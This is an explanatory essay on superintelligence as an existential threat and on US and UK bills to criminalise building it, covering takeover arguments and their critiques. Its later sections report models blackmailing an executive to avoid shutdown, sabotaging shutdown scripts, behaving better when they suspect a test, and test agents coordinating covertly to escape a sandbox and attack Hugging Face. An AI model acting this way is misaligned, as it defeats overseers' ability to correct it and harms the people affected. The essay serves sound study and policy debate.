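# Superintelligence as an existential threat, and proposals to punish those who build it

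## What superintelligence means, and three ways to treat its makers as a threat

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that outperforms humans at essentially every cognitive task, from scientific research and military strategy to the design of better AI. Nobody has built such a system. Many leading AI companies say they aim to build one in the coming decade, according to the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. Some researchers, campaigners and legislators think it could end human control of the future, or human life. A few of them have stopped asking companies to slow down and now ask legislatures to pass laws that would imprison people who build it.

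Whether building a mind better than ours at everything should be a serious crime depends first on what the terms mean. Definitions of "superintelligence" differ somewhat, and "treating the makers as a threat" can mean anything from a damages claim to an air strike.

### The definitions

The British mathematician Irving John Good wrote the earliest well-known definition of superintelligence in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), a paper that most accounts date to 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Much of the debate still relies on his inference that, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could then design better ones again, resulting in what Good called an "intelligence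 explosion".

Irving John Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. Short accounts, such as History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, tend to omit that condition. Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he was not arguing for prohibition.

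In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term without limiting it to machines. His definition covers any mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field that matters (p. 22, according to the online *Superintelligence Reading Group*). A biologically enhanced person could therefore qualify, though current debate is almost entirely about AI.

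The Future of Life Institute describes superintelligence, in wording close to Bostrom's, as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Its Statement appeared on 22 October 2025 with signatories as different as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, as Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. It now has more than 71,000 signatories. They call for a prohibition on development until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. The text contains no penalty, so a person could sign it and still strongly oppose prison for developers.

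*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Google DeepMind, defines superintelligence more strictly, as a system more capable than large organizations of humans. A system that outperformed every living chemist at chemistry and every living general at strategy, but not a drug company with 50,000 employees, would meet Good's definition but not DeepMind's. The Statement's phrase "all humans" could mean each person individually or everyone together. The ban in the US House bill is closer to Good's definition. It covers AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

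Superhuman skill in one field does not meet any of these definitions. Genewein and colleagues rule out both AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any person, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Human-level ability does not meet the definitions either. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a system that can learn and perform almost any intellectual task that a human can. Genewein and colleagues place AGI at roughly the level of the median human.

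People disagree about where today's systems fall. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* reports that most experts still class chatbots as narrow AI, the category of AlphaGo. That label seems a poor fit, since Genewein and colleagues credit current models with a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and with translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. The first paper also uses a better word, "jagged", because the models are very good at mathematics and writing but poor at storing long-term memories. When OpenAI released its model Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Even if he is right, AGI is not superintelligence, and a law against superintelligence alone would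 leave human-level systems legal. Drafters therefore also target precursors, which are capabilities or activities short of superintelligence that lead to it, such as AI that automates AI research.

President Trump has renamed AI in general "Super Intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*, so a White House document with those words in its title may be about ordinary chatbots.

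### Training, alignment and control

A model like Astra is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out more or less random. During training, the function receives a stretch of text and guesses what comes next. The training program measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. After trillions of words, the guesses are very good. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the program scores whole answers or finished tasks and shifts the parameters towards whatever scored well. Engineers choose the data and the scoring, but they do not write the resulting behaviour line by line, and they discover much of it through testing.

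Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that all this takes. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters by the number of word fragments in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion fragments therefore needs about

6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^25 operations,

which happens to be the level at which the US House bill would start to count a system as "advanced". Regulators like the measure because they can work it out from the chips and the running time, before anyone knows what the model can do.

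But the threshold measures computing input, and the same amount of computation achieves more every year. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year. At that rate, 10^25 operations in two years' time will do what 9 × 10^25 do now. (The House bill's drafters seem to have anticipated this, since the official in charge would adjust the threshold annually.) Chips also deliver about 1.5 times more computation per dollar each year, and spending on them has grown about 2.5 times a year. The product of the three factors is 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to a tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". A decade of that growth would multiply effective compute by ten billion, but they do not promise that it will last that long, and they think current methods may equally well reach their limits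 by about 2030.

The four routes they describe from AGI to superintelligence are more compute, a new kind of AI design, Good's loop of AI improving AI, and a large collective of cooperating agents. The last poses a problem for anyone who wants to punish a maker, because such a superintelligence might arise from many systems, each lawful on its own and each with a different owner.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. This is difficult because training rewards whatever the scoring measures, which may not be what the makers meant. A model that earns points when its software passes a test can learn to write better software or to tamper with the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites growing experimental evidence of models that exploit tests in this way and learn to hide their plans to do so.

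Humans control a system if they can correct it or shut it down, whatever its goals are. A misaligned system that they can still shut down is a nuisance and perhaps expensive. The Safety Report defines loss of control as systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes and adopts this definition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes cases in which people deliberately release highly autonomous systems. Whether the release was deliberate would matter a good deal to a criminal court.

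People also use "loss of control" far more loosely. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that a chatbot getting round one of its own guardrails is technically a loss of control, and sets out a scale from the research organisation Apollo Research to distinguish cases by severity. "Deviation" is harm too small to have national consequences. "Bounded" loss of control is severe damage that people can still contain, with difficulty. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent.

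According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, who wrote the US Senate bill, justifies it by citing the incidents of summer 2026. In one of them, OpenAI test models escaped an isolated environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. On this scale, that incident looks like a deviation. The case for treating superintelligence as an existential threat concerns strict loss of control, so it takes a further argument to get from such an incident to that threat.

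### Extinction and disempowerment

An existential threat is something that could kill all humans or permanently take away humanity's control of its future. In the second case, people go on living, possibly in comfort, but they no longer decide anything important and cannot regain that power. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* points out that irreversible loss of control will not always end in extinction, and that outcomes range from dystopia to the complete marginalization of humanity. The US bill covers both threats, since its definition includes systems able to carry out the "destruction or disempowerment of humanity" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

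Disempowerment is easier to believe in than extinction, because a machine that set out to kill everyone would presumably have to escape human control first, and it might escape without having any reason to kill anyone. Disempowerment is also easier to take lightly. Practically everyone agrees that killing all humans would be the worst crime possible, but a reader might reasonably wonder how bad it would be to live under competent machines, and whether risking it deserves the same punishment. Criminal law has no close match for disempowerment. The nearest is probably the overthrow of a government, and the UK bill takes a similar approach by targeting AI that can displace or subvert "relevant human authorities", as quoted in Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

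### Three meanings of "threat"

The plainest way to treat the makers as a threat is to treat them as criminals, as bills before the US Congress and the UK Parliament would do, though neither has become law. Under the US bill, individuals could get up to 20 years in prison, which the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office likens to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a legal action that dissolves a company, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. The UK bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drew up and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced, would create new offences with large fines or imprisonment. A person could commit these crimes before anyone had come to harm, which makes them endangerment offences, like drunk driving.

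Civil liability also treats a maker as a threat, but in the way the owner of a weak dam is one, as someone who ought to pay for the risk to the people downstream. An injured person sues, shows that the defendant caused the damage and usually that the defendant was careless, and the court orders compensation. Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. According to Out-Law's summary of work by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, English law already allows both kinds of claim over AI. A doctor or architect who relies on AI without reasonable care could be liable, and so, under product liability rules, could a business that was not at fault. These cases involve harms of ordinary size, where the claimant is alive and the defendant can pay. To fit an existential threat, liability would have to apply before any harm occurred, perhaps through compulsory insurance or a levy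 on dangerous work. Even then, anyone able to pay could still build superintelligence.

The remaining meaning comes from national security. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, Des Browne, a former UK Defence Secretary, argues that developing superintelligence is a threat on the scale of nuclear war. He considers it worse in one respect, because a nuclear weapon cannot improve itself, replicate itself or resist being shut down. He proposes peaceful remedies, first a ban in Britain and then a coalition of states that agree to a global ban.

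But governments sometimes respond to threats of that size with force instead of prosecution, as Israel did when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. A state that believed a rival was close to superintelligence could reason the same way and sabotage the rival's data centres, or attack them with engineers inside. Browne does not propose this, but anyone who accepts the nuclear comparison has to say which responses it justifies.

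The three approaches differ largely in who decides and how much proof they need. A criminal court can act before the catastrophe, but only on proof beyond reasonable doubt. A civil court needs proof only that a claim is more likely than not, but it normally waits until damage has occurred. A government planning sabotage needs only to trust its own intelligence reports, which makes sabotage the fastest of the three and the easiest to get disastrously wrong. A single law can also combine elements of these approaches, as the US bill would by including export controls and international agreements alongside prison terms.

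### What a judge of such a proposal has to decide

The order of the questions matters, because a "no" to an early one can make the rest idle.

1. Is the danger real? The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found too little evidence to determine reliably whether and how the abilities and tendencies of today's models would scale up to loss of control. Certainty is not necessary here, since the law punishes plenty of risks that usually come to nothing, but some view of the size of the risk is.
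2. If it is real, does it justify punishing people, when fines, licences and lawsuits are available? The law on weapons of mass destruction and on human cloning gives something to compare with.
3. What do the bills actually forbid, and whom would they punish: the company, its chief executive, the engineer who started the training run?
4. Could a court recognise the forbidden system, ideally before anyone switches it on?
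5. Could a prosecutor prove the case, including what the accused knew about the risk, and would the penalties survive a constitutional challenge?
6. Could anyone enforce the law against a hidden project, or against a laboratory in a country that never passed it?
7. What would it cost, and would milder rules buy most of the safety for less? When Rep. Yassamin Ansari called for a ban in November 2026, one of the replies, as Tom's Hardware reported, came from a user who claimed to have terminal lung cancer and asked her to reconsider, because medical research with AI might save his life.

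## The argument that a mind better than ours at everything could end human control

Nobody has a superintelligence to study, so the case for treating it as an existential threat begins with an argument about what such a system would do. Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version in *Superintelligence*, and philosophers and AI researchers have been repairing and attacking it ever since. It needs five premises:

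1. People can build a system that outperforms humans at essentially every cognitive task.
2. Training will not reliably give that system the goals its makers intend.
3. Most of the goals it could have instead would make power and survival useful to it, so it would pursue both.
4. Its greater ability would be enough to take power from people who resisted.
5. People could not correct the first failure, because by then the system could stop them.

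If all five premises are true, whoever builds the system ends human control of the future, whatever they meant to do. Many readers will accept a mild version of each, but the conclusion follows only from strong versions, and most of the disagreement is about whether anyone has established those.

### Building it, and the intelligence explosion

The reasons to think people can build a superintelligence are mostly physical. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) points out that the human brain runs on about 20 watts, has to fit inside a skull and relies on neurons that fire at most a few hundred times a second. A modern processor's clock runs about ten million times faster, and a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. These figures make it hard to believe that evolution produced the best mind physics allows, although clock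 speed is not the same as intelligence and the figures don't show how to build a better mind.

Good's intelligence explosion, in which AI designs better AI, would bring such a system much sooner. David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the explosion rests on assumptions about growth that its defenders have not supported. One of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014 the chip industry kept to Moore's law, under which hardware capacity doubles roughly every two years, but only by putting vastly more money and labour into research. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper gives an estimate that the productivity of that research fell eighteenfold. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) surveys such criticisms and lists other possible obstacles, including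 shortages of computing power and the difficulty of telling whether a modified system is better.

Endless self-improvement can also add up to very little. Suppose a system gains 50% in its first generation, then 25% of its original ability, then 12.5%, and so on forever. It never gets past double its starting point, as *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) notes. The exact conditions for an explosion are in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). If generation n takes time T_n and adds ΔA_n to the system's ability, ability becomes infinite at a finite date exactly when

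Σ T_n is finite and Σ ΔA_n is infinite.

Gains that shrink as 1/n still add up without limit. If the generation times shrink as 1/n^1.01, they total only about 100 times the length of the first generation, so the explosion happens. Even enormous gains per generation produce no explosion if the generations do not shorten fast enough. No real machine becomes infinitely able, but the theorem is useful because it separates two questions that people tend to confuse: how much each round of research adds, and how quickly a round can finish when it still needs chips, electricity and experiments.

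Thorstad's critics have replied, for instance in *Rebooting the singularity*, and his own chip example gives them some support. Hardware kept doubling while ideas got harder to find because the industry hired more researchers. If AI systems do the research, every improvement in AI also increases the research staff. It is an open question whether that increase would outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

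The argument for danger does not depend on an intelligence explosion, though. Carlsmith puts little weight on one, and a superintelligence that took forty years of ordinary progress would satisfy the first premise just as well. An explosion would affect how much warning people get, so Thorstad's objection mainly weakens the premise that a first failure could not be corrected.

### Unintended goals

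Scher, Abecassis and colleagues write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can adjust a model's billions of parameters by hand to give it a particular goal, or say with certainty how it would act in situations unlike its training. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns for a worldwide halt.

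Training can go wrong because it scores the wrong thing, or because a model learns the wrong goal from the right score. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a simple agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. The agent came to value the keys as well, and when the researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected those and ignored the chests. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined the same kind of problem on a larger scale, with a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everybody on Earth tumours to run enough medical trials.

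Thorstad does not think such examples show that misaligned AI would be catastrophic. Misalignment comes in degrees, and an AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. The argument needs a system that cares so little about the disempowerment of humanity, or so much about something else, that it would disempower humanity to get what it wants. The key collector was a very simple program, whereas language models have absorbed much of what people think about right and wrong. When Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure, it refused and gave the obvious moral reasons. Carlsmith also thinks it plausible that training hard against every visible sign of power-seeking would remove much of the problem.

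GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that the model knows what people want. It is weaker evidence of what a far more capable system would do with a lot to gain and nobody watching, since a fraudster could also pass an ethics exam. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how training could produce a system that knows what people want but doesn't act on it. Seeking power often leads to useful results, which trainers reward. If they penalise power-seeking only when they see it, they may end up rewarding it when it is hidden.

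Still, Thorstad is right that the burden of proof lies with those who predict catastrophe. Nobody disputes that training sometimes goes wrong, but odd behaviour in small programs does not establish that the errors will grow to a catastrophic size as systems become more capable.

### Power as a means to almost any end

Bostrom makes two claims that connect unintended goals to a struggle over power. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so greater intelligence does not make a system kind. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI programmed to lose at chess, which would not come to see the merits of winning if it became more intelligent.

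The instrumental convergence thesis holds that a wide range of final goals call for the same means, such as staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged and acquiring resources. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Together, the two theses suggest that people could predict that a superintelligence would want power without knowing anything else about what it wants. Even if it did not hate anyone, humans would be in its way because they can switch it off and are using the resources.

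J. Dmitri Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that this reasoning has a gap, because something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is not likely to try to become one, because he would rather keep the time it would take. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and uses decision theory to work out which choices would be rational given those desires. He finds that Sia tends towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve her current desires and give her more choices later. He finds no general tendency towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. For example, if Sia only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, she has no reason to design new technology first, because that would delay the milk.

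Some researchers question even the claim that agents tend to keep their desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality does not require them to, and *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentions an agent that rewrites its goals so that it always honours contracts, which makes it easier to do business with.

Thorstad objects that an agent can want something without wanting it strongly enough to override its other values. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank even if they were sure to get away with it, because robbery would violate their other values. Hardly anyone wants to rule the world. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the same point about survival. Surviving may serve one of an agent's goals and damage the others, so predicting that it will resist shutdown requires knowing all its goals and how much each one counts.

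Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis but first shows where it fails, using an example in which an agent faces ten possible outcomes and chooses between two offers. The first offer lets the agent rule out any one outcome and gives it one of the other nine at random. The second lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 25%, with the other nine equally likely to make up the rest. An agent that likes nine outcomes and dreads the tenth should take the first offer, which guarantees an outcome it likes, whereas the second leaves an 8% chance of the one it dreads. An agent that likes only one outcome should take the second offer, which gives it a 25% chance of getting that outcome, compared with 11% under the first. Neither offer gives the agent more power in a sense that would let an outsider predict its choice.

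But the ambiguity disappears for extreme amounts of power. If an agent could bring about any outcome it liked with certainty, no other position would be better for it, whatever its goals. Near-absolute power would be almost as good. So if a system has a good chance of getting that much power, most goals would give it reason to try, unless it already expects to do very well without it or trying would seriously set back its goals. In a world of many rivals where none can hope to dominate, Tarsney thinks the thesis may predict relatively little. His defense of the thesis therefore depends on the next premise, because power-seeking is a good prediction mainly for a system that could win.

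It also assumes ignorance about the system's goals. Tarsney does not claim that real systems will have anything like random goals, and developers who train against power-seeking are trying to ensure they don't. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which defends a version of the convergence argument, concedes to Gallow that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction".

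### From ability to power

People decide whether chimpanzees survive, even though chimpanzees are stronger. Writers on AI often use this comparison to show that intelligence brings power. Carlsmith finds it suggestive but lists problems with it. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. A single human with no education or tools might well do worse in the wild than a chimpanzee. Human power seems to come in large part from accumulated knowledge, equipment and cooperation among many people, and a new mind does not get those just by being intelligent.

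It would have to acquire them, and Carlsmith describes how it might. It could pay, persuade or blackmail people. It could influence politics, invent better weapons or coordinate thousands of copies of itself more closely than any human army coordinates its soldiers. Much of this could be peaceful, since a system that sells valuable services gains power as a successful company does.

The objection that ability is not power applies to nearly every item on that list. A mind that designs a new weapon still needs a factory, and many kinds of science need laboratories, staff and slow physical experiments. These take time, and people may notice. People would also have their own AI systems to defend them, and the world's infrastructure suits humans better than machines. Carlsmith thinks that even if misaligned systems had already done a trillion dollars' worth of damage, about six times the cost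 of Hurricane Katrina, humanity would more likely than not keep control.

The strength of this objection depends on how much people have already handed over to AI. A superintelligence in a sealed data centre, with no money and no human allies, would need to take many steps before it controlled anything. One that already runs the factories, writes most of the software and advises the generals could skip most of those steps. The second situation seems more realistic because businesses will pay for AI to run things, though it would take years to develop and people could decide to stop partway.

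### The first failure

Engineers usually make technology safe by watching it fail and fixing it. Scher and colleagues argue that this method does not work for superintelligence, because the hardest alignment problems are likely to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a mistake. Good behaviour before that point would be poor evidence of safety. Carlsmith notes that a misaligned system with long-term goals may have reason to behave well long after its release, for as long as openly seeking power carries too much risk of detection. Such a system might also resist attempts to correct it, unlike fallout from a nuclear accident, which is only difficult to clean up.

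However, weaker systems will probably fail first, where people can see them. Carlsmith expects many such warnings, perhaps AI systems that steal money or seize control of infrastructure, and he expects people to react, as they have before. Nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States, nuclear weapons have spread less than he would have predicted in 1950, and people have refrained from cloning humans even though it could be profitable. The US bill to ban superintelligence is also such a reaction, since its sponsor cites the AI incidents of summer 2026.

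Warnings help only if people have time to act on them. If Thorstad is right about diminishing returns, people might get decades of small failures to learn from. But if AI research speeds itself up until a year's progress takes a few weeks, they might get only one or two such failures, during a commercial race in which careful companies fall behind. The premise is probably false if progress is slow, but quite plausible if it is fast.

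### Losing control without a takeover

People could also lose control without any machine trying to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot run without people. The second reason is easier to miss because it has always been true. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of US output for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI does the work more cheaply, people lose their wages, and businesses then lose much of the spending that guided what they produced. A government funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens think.

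Humans could lose control without anyone wanting it. A company that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that does not. Workers stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes companies more dependent on AI. In the milder outcome, people stay rich through shares or government payments, while most economic activity has less and less to do with them. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities. Alignment in the usual sense would not prevent either outcome, because every system could be doing exactly what its owner asked.

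Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this story leaves out politics. All its feedback pushes society towards disaster, and nobody seriously opposes the slide. Real people organise and fight back, and Jedlička thinks that the expectation of superintelligence alone could cause major conflict before the technology arrives. Kulveit and colleagues have an answer, which is that companies that profit from replacing people will spend some of the profits on shaping laws and public opinion, so people who lose economic power also become less able to resist politically. Jedlička's objection gives good reason to doubt that the slide is inevitable, but less reason to think that resistance would succeed.

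This route doesn't require an AI that seeks power or a successful coup, so it avoids the weakest parts of the main argument. It also gives less support to punishing the makers of superintelligence, because the harm comes from millions of ordinary business decisions. Many of those decisions might involve AI well short of superintelligence, and it would be hard to say which of them to treat as a crime.

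### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith tried to estimate the probability of an AI takeover. He divided the scenario into six steps, gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones had come true, and multiplied the probabilities. His steps require less than superintelligence, because they concern systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy, and that make plans that take into account what power would let them do.

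| Step, by 2070 | His probability | Total if this step alone rises to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 7.5% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 6.1% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 12.2% |
| Some misaligned ones seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.5% |
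| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 12.2% |
| That amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%. The inputs are judgments, which he calls unstable and subjective. He kept the second at 80% because collections of specialised tools might do most of the work without any planning of their own. He set the third at 40% because controlling a trained system's goals looks difficult, while testing might expose many problems before release, and fear of lawsuits and regulation makes risky systems less attractive. The 65% for serious damage reflects the number of developers, some of them careless, set against the warnings he expects people to have had by then.

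In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Raising the probability of the third step from 40% to 80%, with the others unchanged, would be enough to double the total to 10.3%.

The last column of the table shows that the difficulty of alignment and the growth from serious damage to total disempowerment could raise the total most. The total is 29% with both at 95%, but only 13% with the other four steps at 95%. Halving the probability of any of the six steps halves the total, but Thorstad's doubts about extreme misalignment and the doubts about turning ability into power apply mainly to the same two steps. If those doubts lowered both to 10%, the total would be 0.3%.

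For someone judging a ban, 5% is also the wrong number to use. It includes the chance that such systems never become feasible or that nobody has much reason to build them, in which case a ban would have nothing to do. What a legislator needs to know is how dangerous the systems are if people can build them and want to. Leaving out the first two steps gives

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.099,

or about 10%, on Carlsmith's original and more optimistic inputs. A true superintelligence would presumably be more dangerous than the weaker systems he had in mind, so the figure for it should be higher, though nothing in his report says by how much.

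Carlsmith warns that this method can make the total too low. People hesitate to give any single step a very high probability, so splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the total. When judging a later step, they may also fail to fully imagine that the earlier ones have come true. And a catastrophe could happen without one of the steps, which makes the total a lower bound. A reader of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that a 5% estimate means being about 95% sure that no such disaster will happen before 2070, which the reader found far too confident. Other biases could make the estimate too high. Carlsmith says that he mostly discusses the subject with people who already worry about it, and that very specific visions of the future generally turn out wrong.

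### Near certainty

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think that all such figures are much too low. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence would cause human extinction if people built it with "anything remotely like current techniques" and about as little understanding of AI as they have now (quoted by Scher and colleagues). Their claim is about the kind of superintelligence that companies are on course to build, not every possible kind.

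That condition changes most of the argument's claims about what might happen into claims about what would happen. Yudkowsky pictures a map of all possible minds on which humanity is a tiny circle in one corner. If training cannot aim at a chosen point on that map, the chance of hitting by luck a mind that wants people to flourish is close to zero, and almost every other mind has a use for the matter that people are made of. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares call building the technology "global suicide" and reject the comparison to a gamble with a 95% chance of riches and a 5% chance of death.

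Near certainty is hard to reach in a six-step argument, however. If each step has a 95% probability, the conclusion has only a 74% probability, and at 99% per step, it has a 94% probability. Yudkowsky calls this way of counting the "multiple stage fallacy", because anyone can make a conclusion look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. Carlsmith replies that putting the same argument into one or two steps can hide how many things have to go wrong, and that some outcomes do require many conditions.

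The map of minds is the weaker part of their case. It supports near certainty only if training picks from the map more or less at random. Gallow grants that assumption for the sake of argument but thinks it is fair to doubt it, since a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want any one of the countless other things on the map. Even a small difference between what the system wants and what its makers intended could be fatal if the system is much more powerful than they are. But nobody knows how small the difference would have to be to be safe, and that uncertainty justifies a wide range of estimates rather than a single estimate of 99%.

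Many people who reject the claim that disaster is certain still think the danger is real. Gallow thinks even the true parts of the convergence thesis may give reasons to worry. Tarsney is unsure that alignment will be hard, but says a 50% chance that the first superintelligence seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. Scher and colleagues, who work at the same institute as Yudkowsky and Soares, base their case for a worldwide halt on a 10% chance of extinction, arguing that no government would tolerate a risk close to that from a nuclear power station.

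The lower estimate of the risk could also justify a criminal law. Near certainty matters more for getting other countries to join a treaty. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that no government that understood the danger would cheat on one, because it would be killing its own people along with everyone else. They concede that a leader who believed there was a 95% chance of riches might be reckless enough to take the gamble.

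## What experiments, incidents and expert surveys show about the danger

Researchers cannot test a superintelligence before someone builds one, so the evidence comes from weaker systems and from people's opinions. Tests on today's models bear mainly on two of the five premises: that training can leave a system with goals nobody intended, and that such goals make power or survival useful to it. They provide much less evidence about whether a system could take power from people who resisted. A real test of whether people could recover from a first failure would have to risk that failure.

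### Blackmail and shutdown in the laboratory

In the 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested 16 models from several developers as email assistants at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model could read and send messages on its own. Some emails revealed that an executive was about to shut it down, and others that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

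According to Anthropic's account, reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models from every major developer in the study showed at least some willingness to blackmail, spy or, in extreme scenarios, do things that could lead to someone's death. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning", not confusion, and said it knew of no such case in real use.

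Critics have some reason to call these scenarios contrived. The researchers had closed off most of the harmless ways for a model to reach its goal, and the inbox contained both the threat and the means of blackmail. A model trained on thousands of thrillers might simply be continuing the story. Anthropic conceded that the situations were artificial, but argued that because companies are giving models more access and less supervision, it is better to discover such behaviour at an invented company than at a real one.

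Anthropic also had Claude state whether it thought the situation was real. Claude blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. This difference makes the blackmail hard to dismiss as play-acting, although a model's statement about its own beliefs is weak evidence. It also makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

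These percentages are rates in a situation that researchers designed to elicit blackmail, so they don't estimate how often an office assistant will blackmail its boss. The study does establish that the safety training of 2025 had not removed the behaviour.

Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, tested resistance to shutdown more directly. They gave models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would run a script that switched the model off. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. They reported in 2025 that some models sabotaged the script in up to 97% of runs, even when told not to interfere with it.

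A desire to survive is one possible explanation. Another is that developers reward models for finishing tasks, and the shutdown script was an obstacle to finishing this one. The behaviour was also far from universal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that most of the results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. The paper also separates three claims that people often treat as one: that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, that some future models will too unless developers do a lot to prevent it, and that some future systems will resist even when resisting would lead to an existential catastrophe. Palisade's test supports the first claim and makes the second more plausible. It gives little support to the third, because a model that edits a script to finish its maths problems has not had to hurt anyone.

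### The attack on Hugging Face

The complaint that experiments are contrived applies less to what OpenAI's models did in July 2026, because nobody wrote the scenario. OpenAI was measuring hacking ability with a test called ExploitGym. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that work on their own with software tools. Each was supposed to break into a practice program through one specified flaw, without contacting other agents or using the internet.

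Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Agents that got stuck discovered that they could leave notes for other agents in a shared store of software packages, and from there some of them found a way onto the internet.

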